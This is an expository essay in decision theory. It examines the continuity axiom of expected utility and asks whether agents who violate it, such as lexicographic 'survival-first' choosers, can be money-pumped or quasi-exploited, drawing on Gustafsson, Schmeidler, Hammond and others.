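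To see why, picture the lotteries as points in a triangle whose corners are the three outcomes. Suppose the agent is indifferent between two points X and Y. By independence, it is also indifferent among all points on the line through them. Now shift both points by the same amount, to X′ and Y′. An even mixture of X and Y′ is the same lottery as an even mixture of Y and X′, because both lie at the centre of the same parallelogram. Since X ~ Y, we can replace Y with X in the second mixture, so an even mixture of X and Y′ is as good as an even mixture of X and X′. By independence, X′ ~ Y′. The agent is therefore indifferent along every line parallel to the first. Unless it is indifferent between everything, it always prefers lotteries further across these lines in one direction. Its ranking then depends only on how far across the lines a lottery lies, and that distance is an expected utility.

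Alchian's chooser ranks lotteries over three outcomes: two candy bars, one candy bar and death. The chooser is never indifferent between two different lotteries, because they prefer the one with the lower risk of death or, if the risks are equal, the one with the higher chance of two bars. If they were indifferent between even one such pair and still satisfied independence, they would accept some risk of death for a second bar.

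With more than three outcomes, Bauch's condition requires more than one pair of equally good lotteries. If we add three candy bars as a fourth outcome, and the chooser values each bar equally, they are indifferent between two bars for certain and an even chance of one or three, but still won't accept any risk of death for an extra bar. For four outcomes, the condition requires three equally good lotteries that don't lie on one line. This chooser has no such three, because lotteries they find equally good must match in both the risk of death and the expected number of bars, and all the lotteries that match in both lie on one line. In general, with n + 1 outcomes, the condition requires n equally good lotteries that span a hyperplane, which is a flat slice with one dimension fewer than the whole space of lotteries.

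Ozbek's weak continuity axiom also concerns indifference, but it is easier to interpret as a willingness to make trade-offs. For any two outcomes other than the worst, there must be two equally good lotteries, one with a higher chance of the first outcome and the other with a higher chance of the second. The lotteries may otherwise differ only in the chance of the worst outcome. In the candy case, some chance of two bars can make up for losing some chance of one, even if the risk of death changes.

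Ozbek derives expected utility from this axiom and two consequences of independence. One is that mixing two lotteries with the worst outcome in the same proportion doesn't change how the agent ranks them. The other is that a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them, or equals both if they are equally good.

These results don't make continuity easier to defend as a norm. Given independence, Bauch's condition is equivalent to the strict version, so anyone who rejects one must reject the other. Bauch's condition is weaker only when independence fails. Bauch gives the example of an agent who ranks lotteries lexicographically, starting with the chance of one particular prize, but treats all lotteries with exactly a 50 per cent chance of that prize as equally good. This agent is indifferent between many lotteries but violates every standard version of continuity. It is also hard to see what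 mistake Alchian's chooser makes merely by never finding two different gambles over candy and death equally good.

### Schmeidler's theorem

The stronger versions can also imply completeness, which many philosophers and economists doubt. In 1971, the economist David Schmeidler considered transitive preferences that rank every option at least as good as itself and at least one option strictly above another. He assumed that, for any given option, the options at least as good as it and those at most as good form closed sets, while those strictly better and those strictly worse form open sets. A set is open if a small enough change to a member never takes it out of the set. Schmeidler proved that such preferences must be complete if the domain is connected, meaning that we can't divide it into two non-empty open sets that don't overlap. The lotteries over a fixed set of outcomes form a connected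 domain, since we can get from any lottery to any other by gradually changing the mixture.

For complete preferences, the assumption about open sets adds nothing, because the options strictly worse than B are just those that aren't at least as good as B. It matters only if the agent might be unable to rank some options.

The person who can't rank a job near their parents against a better-paid job abroad prefers both jobs to unemployment. Suppose a gamble gives them the job near home with probability p and unemployment otherwise. When p is close to 0, the gamble is worse than the job abroad. When p is 1, the gamble is the job near home, which they can't rank against the job abroad. So at some cutoff, say 0.6, the gamble stops being worse than the job abroad.

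If the gamble is at most as good as the job abroad at every probability below a cutoff of 0.6, closedness makes it at most as good at 0.6 too. But it can't be strictly worse at 0.6, because openness would then make it strictly worse at probabilities slightly above the cutoff. So at 0.6 it must be exactly as good as the job abroad. By independence, the job near home for certain is better than a 60 per cent chance of it with unemployment otherwise, and therefore better than the job abroad, so the person could rank the jobs after all. If the cutoff were 1, closedness alone would make the job near home at most as good as the job abroad, which is also a ranking.

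The general proof needs neither lotteries nor independence. Suppose the agent can't rank V against W, and consider the set of options that are worse than both. If an option were at most as good as both but not worse than both, it would be exactly as good as V or W, and the agent could then rank V against W by transitivity. So being worse than both is the same as being at most as good as both, and the set is both open and closed. In a connected domain, only the empty set and the whole domain are both open and closed. V isn't worse than itself, so the set isn't the whole domain, and no option is worse than both V and W. Likewise, no option is better than both. But if the agent strictly prefers anything to anything else, a similar argument shows that some option must be worse than both or better than both, which is a contradiction.

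*Continuity and Completeness under Risk* (Dubra 2010) considers preferences that satisfy independence over lotteries with finitely many outcomes. It shows that any two of completeness, mixture continuity and a stronger form of the strict version of continuity imply the third. The stronger form requires that if A ≻ B, mixing a small enough chance of any lottery C into A still gives a lottery better than B, even if the agent can't rank C against B. *Continuity, completeness, betweenness and cone-monotonicity* (Karni and Safra 2015) shows that weaker axioms can replace independence in this result.

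Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, prove a converse to Schmeidler's theorem. *Connected Incomplete Preferences* (2020) summarises their result as saying that a domain is connected if and only if all preferences of Schmeidler's kind on it are complete. If the domain consisted of two separate intervals, for example, an agent could rank the options within each interval continuously without ever comparing options from different intervals.

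Khan and Uyanık use Schmeidler's theorem to argue against the view that topological assumptions have no behavioural content. They quote, in shortened form, the economist Peter Wakker's remark that such assumptions "merely serve to make mathematical machinery work smoothly". But an assumption that rules out being unable to rank two jobs does more than that. Schmeidler himself warned that topological conditions could have very restrictive consequences, though he thought they lacked intuitive meaning in the behavioural sciences.

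### Which version to defend

McCarthy and Mikkola show that even the ordinary strict version restricts incompleteness when we combine it with mixture continuity and independence. If an agent can rank A against B and B against C, they must then be able to rank A against C. The job-seeker can rank each job against unemployment, so they would have to rank the jobs against each other. Some incompleteness remains possible, but not the kind people usually have about jobs or careers. For instance, an agent might compare lotteries by expected money when they carry the same risk of death, and otherwise be unable to rank them.

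Each condition, taken alone, is compatible with a more ordinary kind of incompleteness. Suppose we score the options separately for family life and career. The job near home scores (1, 0.6), the job abroad (0.6, 1) and unemployment (0, 0). A gamble's score on each scale is its expected score. Anna prefers one option to another if it is at least as good on both scales and better on one. Ben prefers it only if it is better on both, and is indifferent only if both scores are equal.

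A gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the job near home, and unemployment otherwise, scores 0.6 for family and 0.36 for career. Anna prefers the job abroad to this gamble, but can't rank the two if the chance is any higher. Her preferences satisfy mixture continuity but not the strict version, because adding any risk of unemployment to the job abroad lowers its family score below 0.6, and she can then no longer rank it above the gamble. Ben prefers the job abroad whenever the chance is below 60 per cent, but can't rank the two at exactly 60 per cent. His preferences satisfy the strict version but not mixture continuity. Neither Anna nor Ben treats family or career as infinitely important.

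McCarthy and Mikkola call their theorem an impossibility result because they find both kinds of condition about equally plausible in the abstract. One response they consider is to accept both and treat the theorem as a new argument for completeness. But someone who thinks Anna or Ben is rational can reasonably take it as a reason to reject one of the conditions.

A defender of continuity as a norm should therefore defend the strict version, and only for agents whose preferences are already complete. Gustafsson addresses completeness first, and his argument for continuity relies on it, along with transitivity and independence. Given those three axioms, the strict version is enough to derive expected utility for finite lotteries, so the defender doesn't need to assume more. A defender who doesn't want to require completeness could still ask agents like Ben to satisfy the strict version, but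 would need a separate reason to criticise Anna.

This choice avoids the complaint that continuity introduces completeness without stating it. That complaint depends on combining the strict version with mixture continuity, or on Schmeidler's stronger conditions. The choice also avoids objections to bounded utility, which concern topological continuity over infinitely many outcomes. It does not answer the objection from Alchian's chooser, whose preferences are complete, transitive and independent but still violate the strict version.

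## Why does violating continuity not expose an agent to a sure loss?

We can prove that no finite series of offers makes an agent who violates only continuity, such as Alchian's chooser, lose for certain. So we can't use a finite money pump to argue that the chooser is irrational, the way we can with agents who violate completeness, transitivity or independence. We start with two money pumps that work, because the proof relies on a step that fails for their victims.

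### A pump for cyclic preferences

Gustafsson retells a story from 1955 in which a university has offered you a full professorship at $5,000 a year. You would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. You prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it is more prestigious and pays only a little less, and you prefer the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean offers you the assistant professorship in exchange for your contract and $20, then the associate professorship and then the full professorship for another $20 each. If you accept each offer that appeals to you at the time, you end up with your original contract and $60 less.

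The dean's scheme works only if you don't look ahead. Suppose the dean announces all three offers at the start. You can predict that you would accept the last one, so accepting the second means ending up as a full professor who has paid $60. You would rather stop as an assistant professor who has paid $20. So you accept the first offer and decline the second. You have paid $20 for a job you prefer to the one you had, so the dean hasn't exploited you.

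The dean can fix this by asking for the money first, as in the penny version of the argument for transitivity. You can pay $20 now to keep the full professorship and hear no more offers. If you decline, the dean offers you the associate professorship, and if you decline that too, the assistant professorship. You foresee that you would end up as an associate professor, so you pay, although you could have kept the full professorship for free by declining every offer.

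Paying the $20 makes sense given what you would do later. Gustafsson objects to the preferences that lead you to make those later choices. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss, but if the cycle persists as you get poorer, a longer series of offers can cost you more than $1,000,000.

A souring of a lottery is a version that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. For example, the full professorship minus $20 is a souring of the full professorship. A money pump succeeds if an agent that knows all the offers in advance ends up with a souring of what it would have had by refusing them all. The exploiter must not know anything relevant that the agent doesn't, since losing to someone better informed isn't necessarily irrational.

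### A pump for independence

In a problem posed by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Suppose a gambler has this preference and also prefers $1 million for certain to a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Let A be the certain $1 million, B the 10/11 chance of $5 million, and C nothing. An 11 per cent chance of B is a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10. So the gambler prefers A to B, but prefers an 11 per cent chance of B to an 11 per cent chance of A, which violates independence.

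Here is how Gustafsson's pump works on the gambler.

1. The gambler holds a ticket that has an 11 per cent chance of yielding B and otherwise yields nothing.
2. Before the draw, the exploiter offers to go away for $1.
3. If the gambler refuses and the ticket yields B, the exploiter offers to swap B for A.

The gambler prefers A to B, so they predict that they would accept the swap. Refusing to pay would then leave them with an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. They prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, even after paying $1 for it, so they pay. But they could have had the same chance of $5 million for free by refusing to pay and then refusing the swap. However the draw turns out, they are a dollar poorer than if they had refused both.

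The gambler could avoid the loss by planning to refuse the swap and then sticking to the plan, which is called resolute choice. Gustafsson replies that, once the ticket has yielded B, the gambler prefers A all things considered, and that it is irrational to choose against such a preference. Anyone who thinks resolute choice is rational will find this pump less convincing. A lexicographic agent doesn't need to be resolute, because its later preferences never conflict with the plan it likes best at the start.

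### The proof of immunity

We can represent any finite series of offers as a tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others chance selects one with a known positive probability, and every path ends in an outcome. A plan specifies a choice at every point where the agent might have to make one. Suppose the agent maximises lexicographic expected utility, comparing plans by their lists of expected utilities in order of priority. A list w is at least as good as a list v if the two are identical or if w has the larger entry in the first place where they differ.

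The proof needs two facts about these differences. First, multiplying a difference by a positive number doesn't change the sign of its first non-zero entry. Second, if several differences are each either zero throughout or have a positive first non-zero entry, the same is true of their sum. At the earliest position where any of them is non-zero, none is negative and at least one is positive, so the sum is positive there and zero before it.

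An agent with foresight works backwards from the end of the tree. It predicts what it would do at later points and then chooses the branch with the best predicted result. We can show that, from any point in the tree, the plan the agent will follow is at least as good as every other plan.

- At the end of a path there is nothing left to choose, so the claim is true.
- At a chance point, let the branches have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Let the agent's behaviour on branch i have the value wᵢ and some rival plan the value vᵢ, where each wᵢ is at least as good as vᵢ. The agent's behaviour exceeds the rival plan by p₁(w₁ − v₁) + … + pₙ(wₙ − vₙ). By the two facts, this is either zero or has a positive first non-zero entry.
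- At a choice point, a rival plan takes some branch. What the agent would do on that branch is at least as good as the rival plan, and the agent takes whichever branch it expects to go best.

Repeating these steps back to the first offer shows that the agent's plan is at least as good as every other plan, including refusing every offer. A sure loss would leave the agent with a souring of what it would get by refusing them all. The agent prefers what it would get by refusing to any souring of it, so it never follows a plan that leads to a sure loss.

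The proof doesn't use continuity, because it never requires a mixture of A and C to be better or worse than B. If the lists contain only one utility, the proof is the ordinary one that expected utility maximisers are immune to money pumps. The gambler fails at the chance point because they prefer A to B after the draw, but before the draw they prefer a chance of B to the same chance of A.

### The proof in numbers

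The agent that cares first about survival and then about money will toss a coin. If it lands heads, the agent survives with $1,000. If it lands tails, the agent has to take a job that leaves it with $50,000 but carries a 1 per cent risk of dying and leaving nothing. An exploiter announces three offers. Before the toss, the agent can pay $10 to be left alone, and the agent or its estate bears this cost whatever happens. If the agent doesn't pay, it can swap its $1,000 after heads for $10,000 with a 1-in-1,000 risk of dying and leaving nothing, or swap the job after tails for safe unemployment with no money.

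| Plan | Expected survival | Expected money |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $10 | 0.995 | $25,240 |
| Refuse every offer | 0.995 | $25,250 |
| Swap only after heads | 0.9945 | $29,745 |
| Swap only after tails | 1 | $500 |
| Swap after either | 0.9995 | $4,995 |

After heads the agent would refuse the swap, and after tails it would accept. It expects (1, 500) if it doesn't pay and (0.995, 25,240) if it does, so it doesn't pay and ends up with the plan that ranks highest in the table. Paying $10 is a souring of refusing everything, and the agent would pay only if it expected to do something even worse later, which the proof rules out.

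The exploiter can still gain from these trades. If the coin lands tails, it gets a $50,000 job and gives only safety in return. But the agent gets rid of a 1 per cent risk of death, and it values that reduction in risk above any sum of money. Gustafsson's substitute argument for continuity is that agents who violate it pay too much for small changes in risk, but such a payment is not a sure loss.

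### Agents without foresight, and a stricter test

Even a lexicographic agent that never looks ahead avoids a sure loss. In *Money pumping*, Armstrong (2009) considers an agent that accepts every trade that looks like an improvement at the time, with some gambles resolved between trades. Suppose it swaps ApB for CpD. If A were at least as good as C and B at least as good as D, then by independence ApB would be at least as good as CpB, and CpB at least as good as CpD. Since the agent prefers CpD, it must prefer C to A or D to B, so at least one result of the draw leaves it better off than if it hadn't traded. After that result, later trades only improve its position, and the next draw again has at least one result that leaves it ahead. So the trades can't turn out badly in every case, though they can in some.

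Armstrong originally assumed continuity but noted in an addendum that the results don't need it if we state independence in a suitable form. Armstrong still assumes completeness throughout, so the results are slightly weaker than the equivalence Demski cites.

An agent might avoid sure losses and still make choices it could have predicted it would regret. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, borrows an example from Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the total to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. Ordering the radio would be a mistake by his own standards, even though nobody would have used a money pump against him.

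Hammond asks which preferences let us explain an agent's behaviour in every finite decision tree as the avoidance of predictable regrets. When all probabilities are known, these are exactly the preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. If some events have no given probabilities, the preferences must also satisfy a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, which extends the idea behind independence to such events. Hammond adds continuity separately, as in the 1988 derivation, and notes that it excludes lexicographic preferences. The survival-first agent therefore passes a stricter test than immunity to sure loss.

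These results concern finite trees, so they leave open whether an infinite series of offers could exploit discontinuous preferences. But such a series seems able to exploit ordinary preferences too. Gustafsson describes an exploiter who keeps offering you more money. You can stop at any time and keep what you have received, but if you accept every offer, you must return it all and pay a penalty. Anyone who prefers more money to less seems to have a reason to accept each offer, and so to end up with a loss. Gustafsson argues that foresight prevents this, since you wouldn't accept the first offer if you expected to accept all the others. Whether or not that fully solves the problem, violating continuity isn't its source, because you face it even if you maximise expected utility.

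### Stochastic Leximin

The survival-first agent treats one outcome as infinitely worse than the rest, but immunity doesn't depend on this. Gustafsson gives the example of Stochastic Leximin and refers to an unpublished manuscript by Kacper Kowalczyk (2020), *Pumping Discontinuity*. To compare two lotteries under this rule, we find the worst outcome that they give different probabilities, counting equally good outcomes as one. The lottery with the smaller probability of that outcome is better. If there is no such outcome, the lotteries are equally good. (Gustafsson's printed definition has "greater" instead of "smaller", which must be a slip, since the agent would then prefer a certain bad outcome to a certain good one.)

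An agent that follows this rule and cares only about money prefers $1 for certain to a 99.9999 per cent chance of $1 million with nothing otherwise, because only the second lottery carries a risk of getting nothing. The same is true however small that risk is. So the agent prefers $1 million to $1 and $1 to nothing, but doesn't prefer any mixture of $1 million and nothing to $1. Continuity fails in the same way for any three sums of money, including $3, $2 and $1.

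The agent's preferences satisfy the other axioms. Any two different lotteries over finitely many outcomes assign different probabilities to at least one outcome, and the agent can always compare them by the worst such outcome. This is equivalent to ranking lotteries by lexicographic expected utility. The first utility is −1 for the worst outcome and 0 for the others, so its expectation is minus the probability of the worst outcome. The second utility does the same for the second-worst outcome, and so on. A finite series of offers involves only finitely many outcomes, so the list of utilities is finite and the proof of immunity applies.

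An example also shows why this agent would reject a sure loss. Suppose it holds an even chance of $10 or $5. If it pays $1 for nothing, it has an even chance of $9 or $4. It can end up with as little as $4 only if it pays, so it prefers not to pay.

### Would the agent pay for what it prefers?

The pumps for transitivity and independence assume that the victim will pay. If the professor refused to give up even a cent for the contract they preferred, the dean could not take anything from them. Gustafsson therefore adopts a principle called Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, which he regards as a requirement of rationality:

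If X ≻ Y, then there is a souring X⁻ of X such that X ≻ X⁻ ≻ Y.

If you prefer X to Y, you would accept some certain cost, perhaps a tiny one, to get X instead of Y.

Gustafsson also uses the principle to extend the independence pump to someone who prefers A to B but is indifferent between ApC and BpC. By the principle, this person still prefers some souring A⁻ to B. But they prefer BpC to A⁻pC, because A⁻pC is worse than ApC, which they rank equally with BpC. This is the same mistake the gambler made. Gustafsson's more contested pump for completeness relies on a similar assumption.

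Despite its name, the principle concerns small changes in what the agent gets, whereas the continuity axiom concerns small changes in probability. The survival-first agent satisfies the principle but violates the axiom. If it prefers X because X is safer, it would pay any sum of money for X. If it prefers surviving with $1,000 to surviving with $400, it would pay any sum below $600 to get the $1,000. In general, to get what it prefers, a lexicographic agent will give up a good with lower priority than the one that decided its preference, or a small enough amount of the deciding good.

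The principle fails when the only thing the agent can give up is a higher-priority good. Suppose a car buyer cares only about price and colour, and uses colour only to break exact ties in price. They prefer a red car to a blue one at the same price, but would take the blue one to save a cent. The only way to make the red car slightly worse is to raise its price, and any increase makes them switch to the blue one.

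Suppose that, at equal prices, this buyer prefers red to blue, blue to green, and green to red. Their preferences are cyclic, but the dealer can't pump them. The dealer might ask for an extra cent to settle on the red car now. If the buyer refuses, the dealer offers the blue car, and if they refuse that too, a choice between green and red. The buyer expects to take the blue car at the normal price if they refuse to pay the extra cent. They prefer that to a red car that costs a cent more, so they refuse. They end up with a blue car, which is not a souring of a red one.

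Stochastic Leximin violates the principle even though money is the only good involved. An agent that follows it prefers $10 with a 10 per cent risk of nothing to $10 with a 20 per cent risk of nothing. But it would not pay a cent for the safer lottery, because it would then have a 10 per cent risk of ending up a cent below nothing, which the other lottery does not carry. It pays for a lottery only if that lottery's worst outcome is better than the other's. So by Gustafsson's own standards, someone who follows Stochastic Leximin violates another requirement of rationality besides continuity. The survival-first agent is a clearer example of someone who violates only continuity.

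Gustafsson considers a weaker version of the principle for agents that care only about things that come in indivisible units. It requires only that the agent accept some chance of a loss to get what it prefers. Suppose a cent is the smallest coin and you prefer X to Y by half a cent's worth. You won't pay a cent to get X instead of Y, but you will accept a one-in-ten risk of losing a cent. Formally, there must be a souring X⁻ and a probability p below 1 such that XpX⁻ ≻ Y.

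This version doesn't help with the car buyer, who won't accept any risk of losing a cent for a colour. It also comes very close to the continuity axiom. If you prefer Y to X⁻, as the buyer does, then X ≻ Y ≻ X⁻, and the requirement that XpX⁻ be better than Y for some p is half of what continuity requires for these three lotteries. This requirement is weaker than continuity because it applies only when the worst option is a souring of the best, and only one souring has to satisfy it. But someone who thinks it rational to refuse every risk of death for a candy bar has little reason to think it irrational to refuse every risk of losing a cent for a colour.

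So the pumps for transitivity and independence don't presuppose continuity, but they do presuppose that an agent would pay at least a little to get whatever it prefers. They work against agents for whom this is true, including those that put survival before money. A defender of transitivity needs a further argument against someone like the car buyer. Gustafsson defends the assumption on the grounds that anyone who prefers X to Y must prefer it by some margin. However, the buyer could prefer red by a margin measured in colour without being willing to pay a cent for it.

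A defender could instead drop the payment and appeal to regret, as Hammond does. If the red, blue and green cars all cost the same, the buyer will prefer another available car whichever one they choose. This objection applies even though the buyer would never pay to switch. But it is weaker than a money pump, because nobody has taken anything from the buyer. It also does not help to defend continuity, because lexicographic agents never face a predictable regret of this kind.

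## Is it irrational to pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small change in risk?

The survival-first agent never pays for something it could have kept for free, but it will give up $1,000, or $1 million if it has that much, to lower its risk of death by one in a trillion. Gustafsson bases his case for continuity on payments like these and calls the result "almost a money-pump argument". We can use "quasi-exploitation" to mean getting an agent to pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in probability.

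The argument has two parts, one for each way continuity can fail when the other axioms hold. The Lexi-Optimist Pump applies to agents that will take any chance of something good, and the Lexi-Pessimist Pump applies to agents that refuse any risk of something bad.

### Paying for a tiny chance

The dying patient is a Lexi-Optimist because they would give up a million-dollar legacy (B) for any chance of a cure that costs everything they own (A), even though they would die with nothing (C) if not cured.

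The first step uses a principle called Unidimensional Continuity of Dispreference. If you prefer X to Y, you will still prefer X after some sure improvement to Y in one respect, though the improvement may have to be slight. The patient would rather leave a million dollars than nothing, and would still rather leave a million than $1,000. So if C⁺ is death with $1,000, then B ≻ C⁺ ≻ C. By transitivity, ApC ≻ C⁺ for every p, which means the patient prefers any chance of the cure, with no money either way, to dying with $1,000 to leave.

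The second step turns the $1,000 into a price. Suppose the patient has $1,000 and will certainly die without the cure. An exploiter offers them a $1,000 ticket that wins the cure with probability q. If they buy it, they will have no money whether they live or die. The first step shows that the patient will buy the ticket at any q above 0. If q is one in a trillion and the cure would cost the exploiter $1 million to provide, the exploiter receives $1,000 and expects to pay out a ten-thousandth of a cent.

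### Paying to remove a tiny risk

Alchian's chooser is a Lexi-Pessimist, because they prefer one candy bar (B) to any gamble between two bars (A) and death (C).

Gustafsson uses the principle from the previous section that you would accept some sure cost to get what you prefer. Suppose the chooser would pay a cent for the second bar. If A⁻ is two bars minus a cent, then A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B. By transitivity, A⁻ ≻ ApC for every p. So a chooser with two bars and a one-in-a-trillion risk of death would pay a cent to remove the risk, and would still pay a cent if the risk were a million times smaller.

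Because A⁻ has to remain better than B, this derivation shows only that the chooser would pay any price below what the second bar is worth to them, which may not be much. Other agents pay more. Someone who follows Stochastic Leximin and holds a gamble that almost certainly pays $1 million, but might pay nothing, will pay $999,999 to make the million certain, leaving them with $1.

Some violations of continuity aren't vulnerable to either pump. For example, the car buyer from the previous section won't risk paying even a cent more to get a preferred colour. If cars come only in red and blue, we can't make the red car slightly worse without raising its price, so the Lexi-Pessimist derivation can't start. This buyer would pay to reduce the risk of a higher price, but never more than the expected saving, which shrinks to zero along with the risk.

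### How close this comes to a sure loss

The money pumps for the other axioms rely on Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability, which forbids knowingly ending up with a souring of what you would get by refusing every offer. The patient satisfies this principle. Refusing the ticket means dying with $1,000, and buying it means dying with nothing unless it wins. Because the ticket might win, buying it isn't a souring of what the patient would get by refusing.

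Gustafsson therefore introduces the Principle of Limit Unexploitability:

Suppose an agent knows in advance what offers it will receive. It can refuse them all and get X, or follow another plan that gives X⁻ with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If X⁻ is certainly worse than X by a fixed amount ε, the agent doesn't follow the other plan.

He admits that this may be less plausible than the original principle but still finds it compelling, because the exploiter gets a fixed payment while taking on only an arbitrarily small risk of having to provide anything.

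The two principles give different grounds for criticising an agent. The professor who pays the dean $20 to keep a contract ends up with something they like less than what they could have had for free, whereas the patient ends up with a prospect they like more. The patient would keep the $1,000 if the ticket had no chance of winning, because buying it would then be a sure loss.

Selling more tickets doesn't turn this into a sure loss. With $1 million, the patient could buy a thousand tickets at $1,000 each. If each ticket has an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of winning, the chance that at least one wins is about one in a billion. The patient will almost certainly die with nothing, but no finite number of tickets makes this certain. By the proof of immunity, no other finite series of offers can make the patient choose a sure loss either.

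The phrase "arbitrarily likely" is also unclear, because any particular ticket has a definite chance of winning. The principle seems to require that an agent who is offered a series of tickets at the same price, with ever smaller chances of winning, eventually stop buying. But suppose each ticket costs one cent and pays 2/q cents with probability q, so that the prize grows as the chance shrinks and the expected payout is always two cents. At a chance of one in a trillion, the prize is $20 billion. Someone who values every dollar equally satisfies all four axioms and buys every ticket. If the principle covered such a series, it would imply that some expected utility maximisers are irrational.

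If we hold the prize fixed instead, the principle is almost the same as the continuity axiom. It requires the patient to find dying with $1,000 at least as good as the ticket for some small enough q. The axiom already requires this, because dying with $1,000 ranks between surviving with nothing and dying with nothing. The principle also requires Alchian's chooser to find two bars with some tiny risk of death at least as good as two bars minus a cent. The axiom requires the same when applied to two bars, two bars minus a cent, and death.

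So the derivations mostly show that one violation of continuity leads to another. If you violate the axiom and would pay at least a little for what you prefer, you also violate it in a case where only a payment separates the middle option from the best or the worst. This could still be useful if the second violation were more obviously irrational than the first. But someone who thinks it reasonable to refuse any risk of death for a second candy bar will probably think it just as reasonable to spend a cent to avoid that risk.

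The argument's other premises are less controversial here. Gustafsson assumes the other three axioms, which the survival-first agent satisfies, and he assumes that offers like these are possible. He also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force you to choose irrationally in some possible situation, even one you never face, so the patient can't reply that nobody sells such tickets. All the ordinary money pumps need the same assumption.

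### The payment in numbers

Suppose a linear agent, which weighs risk in proportion to its probability, values avoiding a particular loss at $10 million. It will pay up to $10 million times the reduction in the probability of that loss. The survival-first agent regards the same loss as death and has $50,000 to spend.

| Risk removed | Most the linear agent would pay | Would the survival-first agent pay $50,000? |
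|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| 1 in a million | $10 | Yes |
| 1 in a billion | 1 cent | Yes |
| 1 in a trillion | A thousandth of a cent | Yes |

The linear agent is indifferent about paying one cent to remove a risk of exactly one in a billion, because $10 million divided by a billion is one cent. It refuses to pay one cent to remove any smaller risk. A finite value higher than $10 million would lower this cutoff but not remove it.

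The survival-first agent pays the cent at every level, and would pay any finite sum it had. Its behaviour looks strangest in the last row, where it spends $50,000 on a reduction in risk that the linear agent wouldn't buy for a cent. The linear agent's refusal shows only that it values the reduction less, so to criticise the survival-first agent, we need a reason to think that it overvalues the reduction.

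The exploiter's profit doesn't show that the patient is irrational to pay. An insurance company also charges more than it expects to pay out, and its customers can reasonably buy the policy because they care more about the loss than the company does. Similarly, the patient values a one-in-a-trillion chance of the cure more than the exploiter does, although the difference is far larger.

### Continuity of behaviour

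Gustafsson notes that his two cases are similar in structure to a 1998 argument by Peter Hammond, which derives continuity from how an agent's behaviour responds to changing probabilities. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, had already stated a precise condition on this response. It applies to a sequence of decision trees that differ only in their probabilities, which approach those of a final tree. If a choice is acceptable in every tree from some point in the sequence onwards, it must also be acceptable in the final tree.

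Suppose the survival-first agent needs an operation and can choose between two hospitals. At the first, it has a 50 per cent chance of surviving and will have $1,000 left if it does. At the second, its chance of surviving is lower by 1 in m, but it will have $10,000 left if it survives. If it dies, it leaves nothing. However large m is, the agent chooses the first hospital because it is safer. But in the final tree, where the hospitals are equally safe, the agent insists on the second for the extra $9,000. The first hospital is therefore acceptable throughout the sequence but unacceptable in the final tree, which violates the condition.

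The example uses even chances because Hammond's trees leave out branches with zero probability. His condition therefore doesn't apply directly to a risk of death that shrinks to zero, as in the candy case. But if the agent also satisfies independence, we can mix both options with a fixed risk of death and get a case like the two hospitals.

The condition allows a tiny change in probability to abruptly change what an agent does, as long as both options are acceptable at the point where the agent switches. The linear agent will pay a cent to remove a risk slightly above one in a billion and refuse if the risk is slightly below. It satisfies the condition because paying and refusing are both acceptable at exactly one in a billion. The survival-first agent violates the condition because it switches hospitals without any point at which both are acceptable. The need for such a tie is much less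 obvious than the idea that a tiny change in probability shouldn't abruptly change behavior.

Such ties are useful in practice because we rarely know probabilities exactly. When an ordinary agent slightly misjudges a risk near its cutoff, it loses only a little by its own standards. But if the survival-first agent wrongly believes that the hospitals are equally safe, it gives up some chance of survival, which it values above any amount of money. This may make its preferences awkward in practice, but the agent can accept that small mistakes about survival are serious and still think that survival comes first.

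Hammond calls the condition "minor but necessary" and doesn't offer much independent support for it. The condition makes preferences topologically continuous. So if there are finitely many outcomes and the other axioms hold, anyone who rejects the continuity axiom must also reject the condition, which doesn't seem more evident than the axiom.

Hammond's later theory, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, treats continuity similarly. It allows probabilities that are positive but infinitely small, and keeps continuity only for trees whose probabilities are ordinary numbers. He thinks this is reasonable because the theory is meant to extend the standard one. An agent that follows the theory would remove an infinitely small risk of death for free but wouldn't pay a cent to do so, because its utilities are ordinary numbers and the certain loss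 of a cent therefore outweighs the risk. So a theory can use lexicographic expected utility without allowing quasi-exploitation if the infinite differences are in the probabilities rather than the outcomes.

### When the difference is infinite

The main objection to the argument is that the payment may be worth it. If living is infinitely better than dying, then even a one-in-a-trillion chance of living is worth more than $1,000. To call the payment irrational, we would have to assume that the difference between life and death is finite, or at least that the agent should act as if it were. Continuity requires this, so the argument would assume its conclusion.

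Gustafsson replies to this objection that such an agent should presumably pay any finite amount for any increase in its chance of living, however small, which seems fanatical. He concedes in a note that infinite differences in preference "may be precisely what could justify this kind of fanatic behaviour". He concludes that the argument seems compelling if the agent has no rationally permitted infinite differences in preference.

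This concession gives up more than it may seem to. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. Let a be what it gains by getting A instead of B, and b what it loses by getting C instead of B. An expected utility maximiser prefers the mixture ApC to B when

p·a > (1 − p)·b.

If an agent refuses the mixture at p = 0.999999, then b must be at least 999,999 times a. Alchian's chooser refuses at every p below 1, so b would have to be larger than every finite multiple of a. If we measure differences in preference by choices between lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern do, every agent that violates only continuity has an infinite difference in its preferences. The argument would then be compelling only for agents that already satisfy the axiom.

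A defender of continuity could say that rationality doesn't allow infinite differences, but this would need a separate argument. With such an argument, we could establish continuity directly, without imagining an exploiter selling tickets.

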